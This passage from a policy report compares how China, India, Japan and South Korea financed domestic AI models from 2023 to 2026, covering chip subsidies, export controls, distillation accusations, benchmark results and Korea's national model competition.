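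### What companies did and what the state did

The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's V3 model; the Chinese government did not. Liang Wenfeng, the fund's founder, had made money by trading Chinese shares with machine-learning models. The fund bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips in 2021, a year before the United States restricted their sale to China. DeepSeek grew out of the fund's own research in 2023.

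Large technology companies and private investors financed much of the rest. Alibaba funds its Qwen models, which Singapore and several other countries have adapted, from its cloud business. In February 2025 it promised to spend 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It also backs competitors. Moonshot, then about a year old, raised $1 billion from Alibaba and others in early 2024, according to Osawa and Liu, and was soon discussing another round with investors including Tencent, the owner of WeChat. The $1 billion round was nearly 20 times the size of the Singaporean government's whole language-model initiative.

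State money came through several channels, and much of it came late. The largest sums went into chips. The third phase of the national semiconductor fund, in May 2024, had capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). In January 2025, the month of R1's release, the government set up a national AI fund of 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), which is hard to credit with models that already existed. State and private money are also hard to separate, because Chinese central and local governments run guidance funds, which put public money into venture capital funds that private managers then invest.

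Zhipu has the closest ties to the state of the companies discussed here. In March 2025 investment bodies linked to the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into it, but it now depends largely on the stock market for funding. It listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and by July its shares were worth $65 billion, though its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, according to CAISI (2026). Most governments could not find investors willing to value a national champion at 600 times its revenue.

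From about 2023, Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu and other cities also subsidised computing with vouchers that paid part of a company's bill for chip time. The vouchers helped small firms more than companies that needed thousands of chips for months. Cheap electricity probably mattered more than the vouchers. Fortune (2026) notes that power costs less in China than in many parts of the United States, partly because China has invested in generation and transmission.

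Public procurement mostly came after a model had already succeeded. After R1 came out, city governments and state companies hurried to install DeepSeek's models on their own servers. The models were free to download, so DeepSeek gained more prestige than income. Zhipu benefited more from public customers because it sells installations to institutions.

State support for domestic chips has so far had mixed results for developers. In 2025 DeepSeek, with official encouragement, reportedly tried to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips, failed to complete a run, and went back to Nvidia's. Huawei has since improved its systems. Its Atlas 950 links up to 8,192 Ascend chips into a single machine, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. Support for domestic chips may be the state's most important contribution in the long run, but China's catch-up to 2025 relied on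 Nvidia's hardware.

#### People

The state's clearest contribution to the models themselves was the researchers it had trained or employed. Jie Tang, who led Wu Dao at the Beijing academy, had founded Zhipu in 2019 with other researchers from Tsinghua, a public university. Zhipu released its first GLM model in March 2021, while Wu Dao was under way. Zhilin Yang, who had studied under Tang at Tsinghua, helped develop the training method used for both Wu Dao and GLM. After a doctorate in the United States and a first start-up, Yang founded Moonshot in 2023. Zhiyuan Liu, a Tsinghua professor who worked on Wu Dao's Chinese models, co-founded ModelBest, which makes small models.

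The makers of the GLM and Kimi models both trace back to Wu Dao, a public project that never produced a leading model under its own name. Through it, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence gave young researchers access to supercomputers and a large shared task at a time when few Chinese companies would have funded such work. DeepSeek fits this pattern less well because nobody from Wu Dao founded it, but it hired mostly recent graduates of Chinese public universities.

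These people might have built companies even without Wu Dao, though this can't be tested. Still, the academy turned to smaller models just as its alumni's companies scaled up. China's record is good evidence that a country other than the United States can come close to the frontier, but weaker evidence that a government can, because no state laboratory or public consortium in China has done so.

### Where Chinese models stood in late 2026

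On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as V3. Moonshot chose to publish results on 35 benchmarks. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Artificial Analysis, which ran its own tests, ranked K3 third, behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

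*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by the British and American government AI testing bodies, found a larger gap in cybersecurity, a harder field. It found K3 significantly below the newest frontier models at tasks such as writing exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws.

On 23 October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro. It keeps K3's pretrained base and differs mainly in having had much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It scored 55 on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot has since published the weights.

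On that index, K3.1 Pro's lag at release was only the time since Anthropic released Opus 5.5. This is the best result for any Chinese model and the closest any country has come to the American frontier. It needs some discounting because it is a release-day figure on a single index. Moonshot also deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before publishing the weights, so cybersecurity tests will understate what the company can do.

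Epoch AI and CAISI measured less favorable lags for Chinese models, of seven and eight months, but both measurements predate K3. A cautious estimate for late 2026 is that the best Chinese model is level or up to a few months behind on broad public tests, and further behind on private tests and in cybersecurity.

Developers also need computing power to run a model for millions of people. Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) reported that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions four days after announcing K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Releasing a model's weights openly eases this shortage because other companies can then host the model. Scientific American reports that this makes open release more attractive to Chinese developers, whose computing power is limited.

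### Chips and the rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, and tightened the rules a year later to cover the H800. Chinese companies adapted by using chips they had already bought, writing more efficient software, and renting Nvidia chips in other countries. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of breaking the rules outright. According to Stan (2026, *White House*), he said the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, and had used others in Thailand, probably to train its models. He did not publish evidence, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

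A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close the overseas route by requiring licences before data centres abroad can supply Chinese companies with large amounts of computing from advanced American chips. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026) that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing.

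If each Moonshot model came out three months behind the best American one, and the lag then grew by a month every month until the next, releasing a model every six months would give an average lag of six months and a peak of nine. Releasing one every year would raise the average to nine months and the peak to fifteen. The real effect of slower releases would probably be larger, because a company with fewer chips would also train weaker models. But China has several developers, and others release models in between Moonshot's.

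The rule is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect. Alvin Wang Graylin, writing for the Asia Society, describes China's shortage of computing power as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", because laboratories have reorganised around it. But the companies themselves expect delays, and their forecasts are a better guide than outside optimism.

### Distillation

American companies also accuse Chinese ones of training on the outputs of American models. In February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek employees had disguised their access to OpenAI's models in order to collect outputs. The same month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot. In July Kratsios said Moonshot had built a "sophisticated internal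 platform" for distilling American models and had switched access methods to avoid detection.

If these numbers are right, they are large enough to matter. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with the help of only about 800,000 example answers, most of them from its own reasoning model. Epoch suggests this is why companies such as OpenAI may want to hide their models' reasoning. A few million good answers from a stronger model could help a lot in post-training, though they could not replace the trillions of tokens needed for pretraining.

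DeepSeek partly answered the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. The company said it had not deliberately trained V3's base model on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that its web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. Moonshot had not publicly addressed the accusations by the end of July 2026, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and that some stressed the model's technical innovations.

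The best evidence that distillation helped Chinese developers is a delay at Zhipu after American companies made distillation harder. Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. This is a single anonymous source, and Zhipu may have had other problems. If the report is accurate, though, Zhipu relied on distillation, and part of China's speed came from copying frontier models.

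### What another government could copy

Many of the technical requirements for building a model like DeepSeek's V3 are now freely available, because DeepSeek published its methods in detail and released the weights. A government can also supply enough computing for the final training run, since several European projects have received more chip time than V3 used. American allies have one clear advantage over China, which is that they can legally buy Nvidia's best chips.

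A government could also copy the Beijing academy by paying researchers to train large models on a public supercomputer and letting them leave to start companies. This takes years to produce results, and it works only if investors are ready to fund those companies. Tang's team had a company from the start, while some of BLOOM's designers went to Abu Dhabi.

Private money on the Chinese scale is much harder to arrange. High-Flyer bought its chips before anyone could promise a return, and Alibaba could finance both its own laboratory and a competitor's. A subsidy can replace some of this money, but a ministry would struggle to defend funding several rival teams while expecting most to fail. Osawa and Liu counted dozens of Chinese start-ups competing to build chatbots in 2024, and only a few of them still matter.

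Chinese companies also did not have to beat ChatGPT in their home market. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and Chinese censors would block them if they did. This gave Chinese companies time to improve, which Germany's Aleph Alpha did not have. They now also compete abroad on price. In one week of July 2026, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Fortune. A European or Asian democracy could shut out American chatbots to give its own companies the same protection, but its citizens and businesses would use worse tools for years, with no guarantee that a local DeepSeek would appear.

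## Subsidised computing for domestic companies in India and Japan, 2024–2026

DeepSeek could train V3 because its parent had bought chips years earlier. Few Indian or Japanese start-ups had such a parent, so from 2024 both governments offered to pay for chip time. Companies submitted plans for models, and the government covered some or all of the commercial data centre bills of those that officials chose. The companies' own engineers did the training. European consortia had also received free computing, but on public supercomputers that they shared with other scientists.

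A ministry that subsidises a company's computing does not have to hire researchers or run a computer itself, and its spending ends with the contract. The end of the subsidy is a problem for the company, which needs chips again for its next model.

### The terms

India set its prices by tender. According to a reply in parliament's upper house (Rajya Sabha, 2025), 19 data-centre companies bid and 10 passed the technical review. They offered 18,693 chips, against a target of 10,000, at an average of 115.85 rupees an hour, 42% below the market price. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) bought computing time in bulk from American cloud companies for the first round of its program, GENIAC. The table converts at 88 rupees and 150 yen to the dollar.

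| | India, IndiaAI Mission | Japan, first round of GENIAC |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Indian data-centre companies | Google and Microsoft |
| Price of an Nvidia H100 for an hour | 92 rupees ($1.05), July 2025 | about 2,400 yen ($16), provisional price of late 2023 |
| Share the state paid | 40% to 100%, depending on the account | all for small firms in the first call, half for large ones |
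| What the state gets back | shares in the company | published models and know-how |

The Indian price comes from Storyboard18's *IndiaAI Mission adds over 34,000 GPUs, backs 500+ proposals for foundation models*. The Japanese price is based on METI's notice to applicants, which set 14 million yen a month for a server with eight H100s, including a 10% margin for other costs and currency movements. The prices probably differ mostly because of timing, since H100s were scarce in 2023, but Japan also paid a foreign cloud company's prices.

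Sources disagree on how much of companies' computing costs the Indian government covers. The press report *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies* puts the bill for the largest recipient, the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI, at 2.47 billion rupees ($28 million), of which the government subsidised 40%. In Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, a person familiar with the scheme says that developers of foundation models pay nothing and that the 40% rate is for other work. An explainer from PIB, the government's press office, mentions support for up to 25% of computing costs through grants and equity.

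The shares help to reconcile the first two accounts. Free Press Journal reports that Sarvam gave the government debentures, a form of debt that must convert into shares, which should become 1–2% of a company valued at $1.5 billion, or $15 million to $30 million. Both the whole computing bill, at 1.9% of the company, and the 60% left after a 40% subsidy, at 1.1%, fall within that range. So the state probably covered the full bill and took shares for at least the part it did not count as a subsidy. If so, India made an investment that could pay for itself, unlike any of the European programs.

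Japan attached more conditions to the training. It limited support to six months a round and barred companies from training on the data behind Jaster, the Japanese test collection that GENIAC used to evaluate their models. In the third round, METI told applicants to find their own chips and ruled out chips belonging to universities and public research institutes. Reviewers also gave credit to applications with a clear route to practical use.

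### India

In Delhi in June 2023, Sam Altman said that competing with OpenAI on foundation models was "totally hopeless", but that it was his audience's job to try anyway. C. P. Gurnani, then head of the Indian IT company Tech Mahindra, publicly accepted the challenge. In March 2024, India's cabinet approved the $1.25 billion IndiaAI Mission.

The Mission received 506 proposals for foundation models by the end of April 2025, according to NeGD (2025), a government digital agency. It chose Sarvam first, on 26 April, and three more start-ups soon afterwards. The number of teams had reached 12 by February 2026 and 20 by July. South Korea, by contrast, eliminated companies over time.

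Sarvam received 4,096 H100s out of the first 4,423 chips that the Mission allocated. At 92 rupees per GPU-hour, Sarvam's bill would cover about 27 million GPU-hours, or nine months on all its chips. If 92 rupees was the price after a 40% discount, the bill would cover 16 million. Both figures are several times the 2.9 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3 and R1 together.

Deccan Chronicle reports an official total of 9.3 million GPU-hours approved for 237 projects by July 2026, which is less than Sarvam's award alone. The total may leave out the foundation-model companies. The number of chips in the scheme is also a poor measure of use. *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026) describes a pool open to start-ups and universities at about 65 rupees an hour, and 78 of the 190 approved projects belonged to government bodies.

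#### Sarvam's first attempt and its second

In May 2025, a month after its selection, Sarvam released Sarvam-M, made by further training Mistral Small, a French open model. Critics asked why the company chosen to build India's own model had started from a foreign one. The investor Deedy Das called the low number of downloads in the first days embarrassing. The criticism was partly unfair, because Sarvam could hardly have trained a large model in a month, and most governments also adapted existing models.

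Sarvam AI showed its from-scratch models at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 and released the weights. Its *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes two mixture-of-experts models trained in India on the Mission's chips. The larger has 106 billion parameters, about 10 billion of them active, and was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which gives training compute of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller has 32 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active, and was trained on 16 trillion tokens, or 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Sarvam used some of the methods DeepSeek had published, including multi-head latent attention in the larger model and adjustments to the experts' routing scores.

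If H100s ran at a quarter of their peak speed, the two pretraining runs together would have taken about 1.1 million GPU-hours, at most 7% of what Sarvam's award could provide. The company also used chips for experiments, synthetic text, reinforcement learning and speech models, and it may not have used the whole award. Even so, the published models are a small output for that much computing.

The next table compares Sarvam 105B with two free models of similar total size. Sarvam measured the figures in the first three columns, and those in the last come from Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026).

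| Model | Released | General knowledge (MMLU) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | Intelligence Index, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | February 2026 | 90.6 | 78.7 | 45.0 | 18 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (Zhipu) | July 2025 | 87.3 | 75.0 | 57.6 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 90.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 33 |

Sarvam 105B matches the other models on the knowledge and science tests, which are old and public, but trails them on the newer, broader index. The gap was largest on command-line tasks, where it completed 1.5% and GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5%. It beat GLM-4.5-Air on a set of tasks drawn from office jobs. The smaller Sarvam model scored 12 on the index, against 22 for a Qwen model of about the same total size, though the Qwen model uses more active parameters.

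Artificial Analysis also found that both Sarvam models tended to answer questions they should have declined, and so made many factual errors. This is a serious weakness in a model meant for public services.

Sarvam 105B was therefore behind free, open models that were six months older. Its general ability does not support the claim that a government can stay close enough to the frontier to be useful.

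#### Indian languages

The case for Sarvam 105B rests on its performance in Indian languages. Sarvam wrote 110 English prompts and translated them into the 22 languages listed in India's constitution, both in each language's own script and in the Latin letters that many Indians use in text messages. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers for fluency, correct language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won 90% of the comparisons on average, and 84% on science, mathematics and coding.

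Sarvam designed this test itself, and only one of the four criteria, usefulness, covers whether the answer is right. The company judged correctness using reference answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A high score still has some value for people who write Tamil in Latin letters and want replies written the same way.

Training from scratch also let Sarvam design its own tokenizer, whereas developers who adapt a foreign model usually keep that model's tokenizer. Sarvam's tokenizer splits Indian text into fewer pieces than other open tokenizers, and the reduction is largest in languages with little written text, such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri. This advantage doesn't depend on Sarvam's models matching others in general ability.

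#### Param2

BharatGen, a consortium led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, launched Param2 at the same summit. The model has 17 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are active, the same number as in the smaller Sarvam model. BharatGen trained it on about 22 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. According to BharatGen's *Param2 17B A2.4B Thinking*, the first phase of pretraining used 8.5 trillion tokens of English, about 1 trillion of Hindi and 1.5 trillion of other Indian languages.

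At launch, Param2 could handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, which is a few pages of English and less text in most Indian languages. Sarvam 105B can handle 128,000. BharatGen promised a version of Param2 with the longer limit, but a ministry could not have used the launch version to summarise a long report in one pass. Artificial Analysis's April comparison covered Sarvam's models but not Param2, so there is much less evidence of how capable Param2 is.

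In September 2025 the BharatGen consortium won 9.9 billion rupees ($112 million), about two-thirds of the 15 billion that the government was then awarding. Daily Excelsior's *India’s Sovereign AI BharatGen Secures Rs. 988.6 Crore Under IndiaAI Mission* gives the consortium's goal as models with up to a trillion parameters. Business Today (2025) reports that most of the award was for computing and less than a quarter for staff. BharatGen's Param2 model came out five months after the award. Its pretraining needed only about 360,000 GPU-hours, or $400,000 at the Indian price, so it would be wrong to judge the award by that model.

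#### Use since release

Sarvam uses the smaller model in Samvaad, its platform for automated conversations, and the larger one in Indus, its chat assistant. PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) reports more than 100 million interactions for the conversation business, but the count dates from the week of the summit, so it mostly reflects earlier models. The agency that runs Aadhaar, India's identity system, has agreed to use Sarvam's technology on its own servers for voice services and fraud alerts in ten languages. The states of Odisha and Tamil Nadu are planning data centres with the company.

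In November 2026 Sarvam replaced the 105B model's weights with improved ones. Kanchwala, in *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, reports that the upgraded model costs 25 rupees ($0.28) per million output tokens and scores comparably to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's cheapest models. Param2 had about 37,600 downloads on BharatGen's Hugging Face page, while most of the consortium's other models had a few hundred.

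### Japan

Japan's first well-known public model, Fugaku-LLM, was trained without GPUs. A group of universities, companies and the state research institute RIKEN trained it on the Fugaku supercomputer, which runs on general-purpose Fujitsu chips. Chavez notes that the project's documents listed independence from foreign technology as a goal. The model was released in May 2024 with 13 billion parameters. It was trained on about 380 billion tokens using about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of the compute used for GPT-3 four years earlier. The developers had to rewrite much of the standard training software for Fujitsu's chips. The project showed that a country could train a language model without Nvidia's chips, but only at a small scale.

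Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) chose to pay for Nvidia chips. Its *生成AI開発力強化に向けた取組について* (2024) lists a budget of 8.45 billion yen for GENIAC's first round, plus 1 billion yen for a second call, about $63 million in total. Ten companies and institutes shared the funding. Applicants could request 50 servers (400 H100s) for six months or about 30 servers for the last two months, and could make a case for up to 100 servers.

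Japan put far more into data centres than into models. The same budget year included 156.6 billion yen for domestic computing capacity, with up to 50.1 billion for the cloud company Sakura Internet and 42.1 billion for SoftBank. This capacity was not ready for the first round, so the program, which aimed to reduce dependence on foreign technology, initially paid Google and Microsoft for computing.

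| Round | Development period | Projects | State's share for small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February to August 2024 | 10 | all, or two-thirds in the second call |
| 2 | October 2024 to April 2025 | 43 in rounds 2 and 3 together | two-thirds |
| 3 | August 2025 to March 2026 | | two-thirds |
| 4 | from July 2026 | 16 | not stated |

The project counts come from *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて* (Akimoto, 2025), a presentation by a METI official, and METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026). Akimoto describes the first round as building basic strength and the later ones as aiming at practical use. The second round included models for anime production, unstructured forms and pharmaceutical work. The online retailer Rakuten joined in the third round to build a Japanese model that retains information about its users. Only a minority of the later projects tried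 to build a general model.

#### PLaMo

The best-documented general model from the first round is PLaMo-100B, developed by a subsidiary of the Tokyo company Preferred Networks. Abe, Chubachi and colleagues (2024) report in *PLaMo-100B* that they trained it from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, about a third of them Japanese. The model uses all 100 billion of its parameters for every token, so its training compute was 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Each H100 averaged 540 trillion operations a second, so training took about 620,000 GPU-hours.

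PLaMo-100B was trained on exactly 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind recommended in 2022. By 2024 Meta was training far smaller models on many more tokens, because a small model trained on more tokens is much cheaper to run than a larger one of similar ability. PLaMo-100B was therefore expensive to use from its release.

PLaMo-100B's developers reported that it beat GPT-4 in Japanese, and Akimoto lists a similar result, against the later GPT-4o, among GENIAC's successes. PLaMo-100B averaged 73.8% across the six categories of the Jaster benchmark, and GPT-4 averaged 72.2%. PLaMo's lead came from basic linguistic analysis of Japanese sentences, where it scored 57.9% and GPT-4 scored 25.5%. Without that category, GPT-4 would have led by 81.6% to 77.0%. In mathematical reasoning, GPT-4 scored 97% and PLaMo scored 78%.

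A second test, Rakuda, covers Japanese geography, politics, history and society. Answers from PLaMo-100B won 42 comparisons with GPT-4's and lost 36, a margin that could easily be chance, though drawing level on local knowledge was a real achievement. In open conversation the model did worse:

| Model | Conversation in Japanese (MT-Bench) | Coding part of that test | Conversation in English (MT-Bench) |
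|---|---|---|---|
| PLaMo-100B | 7.78 | 4.95 | 7.70 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.00 | 8.40 | 8.40 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 8.93 | 9.10 | 9.02 |

GPT-4 also marked the answers in these tests. Fugaku-LLM's developers had reported a score of 5.5 on the Japanese version, then the best result for an open model built on Japanese data.

The most lasting product of the subsidy may have been the training data. *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter successor to PLaMo-100B that performed about as well. It scored 0.753 on pfgen-bench, a test of writing about Japanese subjects, compared with 0.747 for the older model. Preferred Networks attributes this to better data made after the first model.

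ABEJA, another company that GENIAC supported, adapted Alibaba's Qwen2.5 to Japanese, and its 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.774 in the same table. It did slightly better at writing about Japan than a Japanese model three times its size that was trained from scratch. This result supports adapting a foreign model more than it supports building a domestic base model.

### What the money bought

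| | Sarvam 105B | Param2 | PLaMo-100B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 10 billion | 2.4 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens | 12 trillion | 22 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Training compute, FLOP | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.2 × 10^23 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| Public support | $28 million, also used for other models | $112 million, mostly for later models | part of $63 million shared by ten recipients |

The average recipient in GENIAC's first round got about $6 million, less than a quarter of Sarvam's award. The difference in computing was far larger because a GPU-hour cost more in Japan, so dollar budgets alone don't show how much computing each program provided. At the provisional Japanese rate, the average award bought about 390,000 GPU-hours, while Sarvam's bought at least 16 million. Pretraining PLaMo-100B would have cost about $10 million at the Japanese rate and $650,000 at India's.

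No test covers all three models, but programming tests allow a rough comparison. PLaMo-100B, before post-training, solved 27% of the short problems in a Japanese version of the test HumanEval. Sarvam 30B solved 92% of the original English set with a fifth of the compute. Sarvam had also trained its model to reason, and it worked a year and a half later, when it could draw on DeepSeek's methods. Most of that improvement was available to anyone, so it is stronger evidence of the field's rapid progress than of good choices by India.

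### Companies after the subsidy

Sarvam can now raise its own money. CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026) reports that the IT company HCLTech invested $150 million in a June funding round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion. *Sarvam Secures 87% of Indic AI Funding in 2026, Tracxn Reports* (Das, 2026) reports that Sarvam raised $345 million in the year to late October. That is twelve times the value of its computing award. In July, Sarvam announced a model with more than a trillion parameters.

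The subsidy was probably not the only reason, since private investors had already put $41 million into Sarvam in 2023. The subsidy also did not help the field as a whole. The other Indian start-ups building AI for Indian languages raised $54 million between them in 2026. Sarvam still depends on the state as a customer and a shareholder. In November it appointed a former head of Google Cloud in India as president. *Sarvam's next big bet* (Business Today, 2026) describes turning Sarvam's research into a sustainable business as the harder test. ChatGPT and Gemini are freely available in India, so Sarvam lacks the protection that Chinese companies had at home.

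Some of Japan's recipients have received further government support. Turing, which develops self-driving cars, won GENIAC support for the fourth time in May 2026, according to Washinmura's *Turing Selected for Research and Development of Robot Foundational Models (GENIAC)* (2026). Preferred Networks, an established company before GENIAC, later received a separate government contract to collect 3D data on cities and buildings. From 2026, METI also supported robotics models and the preparation of factory data. Japan chose a new venture, Noetra, for its next attempt at a large general model.

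## South Korea's competition to build a national model, 2025–2026

South Korea ran its national model program as an elimination contest, while India added teams to its program as it went along and Japan soon turned from general models to specialised ones. In June 2025, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a project to build a domestic foundation model with at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). The ministry chose five teams, supported them with chips and data, and planned to drop one after each evaluation until two remained.

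South Korea's competition is the best documented test of the claim that money is enough for a national model program to succeed. The ministry set a target before anyone had trained a model, and several teams worked towards it on the same timetable. An outside firm, Artificial Analysis, scored the models in the second round, whereas most national programs evaluate their own models.

### The rules

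The five teams were consortia led by Naver Cloud, part of the country's main search company; SK Telecom; LG AI Research, part of the LG conglomerate; NC AI, a subsidiary of a games company; and the start-up Upstage. The consortia also included smaller firms and universities. SK Telecom's partners included the games company Krafton, the chip designer Rebellions and two leading universities, according to CNAS.

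Most of the public support came as chip time. In the first half of 2026, each team could use about 768 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are roughly twice as fast as the H100. The ministry promised about 1,000 for the second half (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*). A ministry official put the rent for six months at about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team (Ahn 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). A thousand chips supply about 4.4 million GPU-hours in six months, so the state is paying roughly $6.80 per GPU-hour. Renting one team's chips for six months costs about as much as India's whole award to Sarvam.

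The teams did not all receive the same help from the state, which makes it harder to compare what each did with public money. SK Telecom, for example, supplied its own chips for its first model but received state grants and training data.

#### Ninety-five percent of what?

A percentage of "performance" is meaningless unless the test is specified. In August 2026, the ministry awarded points for benchmarks, expert opinion and user opinion, and compared the Korean teams with one another. It awarded no points for reaching 95% of any standard.

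The results for SK Telecom's A.X K1, one of the first five models, depend heavily on the choice of test. The company's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) compares it with two open Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Zhipu's GLM-4.6, on 23 tests. The table gives the results for seven of these tests.

| Test | A.X K1 | Better of the two Chinese models | A.X K1 as a share of that score |
|---|---|---|---|
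| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 89.8 | 88.4 | 102% |
| Korean general knowledge (KMMLU) | 80.2 | 79.9 | 100% |
| Programming problems (LiveCodeBench) | 75.8 | 76.0 | 100% |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 32.4 | 39.1 | 83% |
| Customer service with tools (τ²-Bench Telecom) | 58.1 | 70.5 | 82% |
| Questions about long documents (AA-LCR) | 36.0 | 54.3 | 66% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8.6 | 13.3 | 65% |

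A.X K1 reached at least 95% of the better Chinese score on 13 of the 23 tests. It did well on tests where all three models scored at least 75%, and badly on the harder ones. The ministry could have declared success in the first round by choosing its tests from the top of the table. The Chinese models were themselves behind the frontier, so even tying them on many tests is not evidence of parity with the frontier.

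The Intelligence Index is a stricter standard, on which a Korean model would have needed 57 to reach 95% of Claude Fable 5's score of 60. The target also rises with every new American release. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, said the project originally aimed to develop a frontier model, but that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

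### January 2026 and the meaning of "from scratch"

The teams presented their first models in Seoul on 30 December 2025. Within days, outsiders were comparing the published weights with those of Chinese models. The head of Sionic AI, another start-up, accused Upstage of deriving its model from Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. Upstage showed its training records at a public session, and the head of Sionic AI apologised.

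The complaint against Naver Cloud was more serious. Its model accepted images as well as text, and the component that converts images into a form the language model can process closely matched one from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver acknowledged taking the component from outside but maintained that the core of the model was its own.

On 15 January the ministry removed two teams instead of one. NC AI had the lowest total score. Naver scored high enough to continue, but the ministry ruled that its model was not independent. Independence required a developer at least to train its model's weights from scratch itself. Naver had built HyperCLOVA, Korea's first model of GPT-3's size, in 2021, so the rule removed the project's most experienced developer. In the newspaper column *독파모 2차 평가를 보고...남은 과제는*, Lee Seung-hyun (2026), an adjunct professor at Gachon University, cites Naver's removal as proof that the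 first round tested whether a team could build a model by itself.

The ministry's rule has the advantage that outsiders can check it by comparing weights. But it covers only one kind of dependence. SK Telecom's model passed, and its report describes a good deal of borrowing:

- A.X K1 uses multi-head latent attention and a method of balancing the experts, both of which DeepSeek had published, and DeepSeek's software carries data between its chips.
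- SK Telecom used a group of open models, some of them its own, to turn existing texts into worked reasoning for pretraining, and took many of the short answers for post-training from open models.
- For reinforcement learning it used a set of prompts from Nvidia, together with translations and data of its own.

None of this breaks the rule, and an inventor cannot take back a published method. But new answers from other companies' models stop coming if the companies stop releasing models. An image component is small, and Naver could have trained a replacement, but training a model without foreign models' outputs would probably have been much harder for any of the five teams.

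The ministry had planned to take four teams into the second round. With only three left, it changed the rules and opened an extra place, which drew more criticism (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). Motif Technologies, a start-up about a year old, won the place in February.

### How much compute A.X K1 took

SK Telecom published enough detail about A.X K1 to estimate its training compute in two ways and compare the results. The first method counts operations. The model has 33 billion active parameters and was pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (33 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming it saw each token once. SK Telecom describes three stages of pretraining, which used 7 trillion, 1.66 trillion and 0.6 trillion tokens. Their total of 9.26 trillion gives an estimate of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

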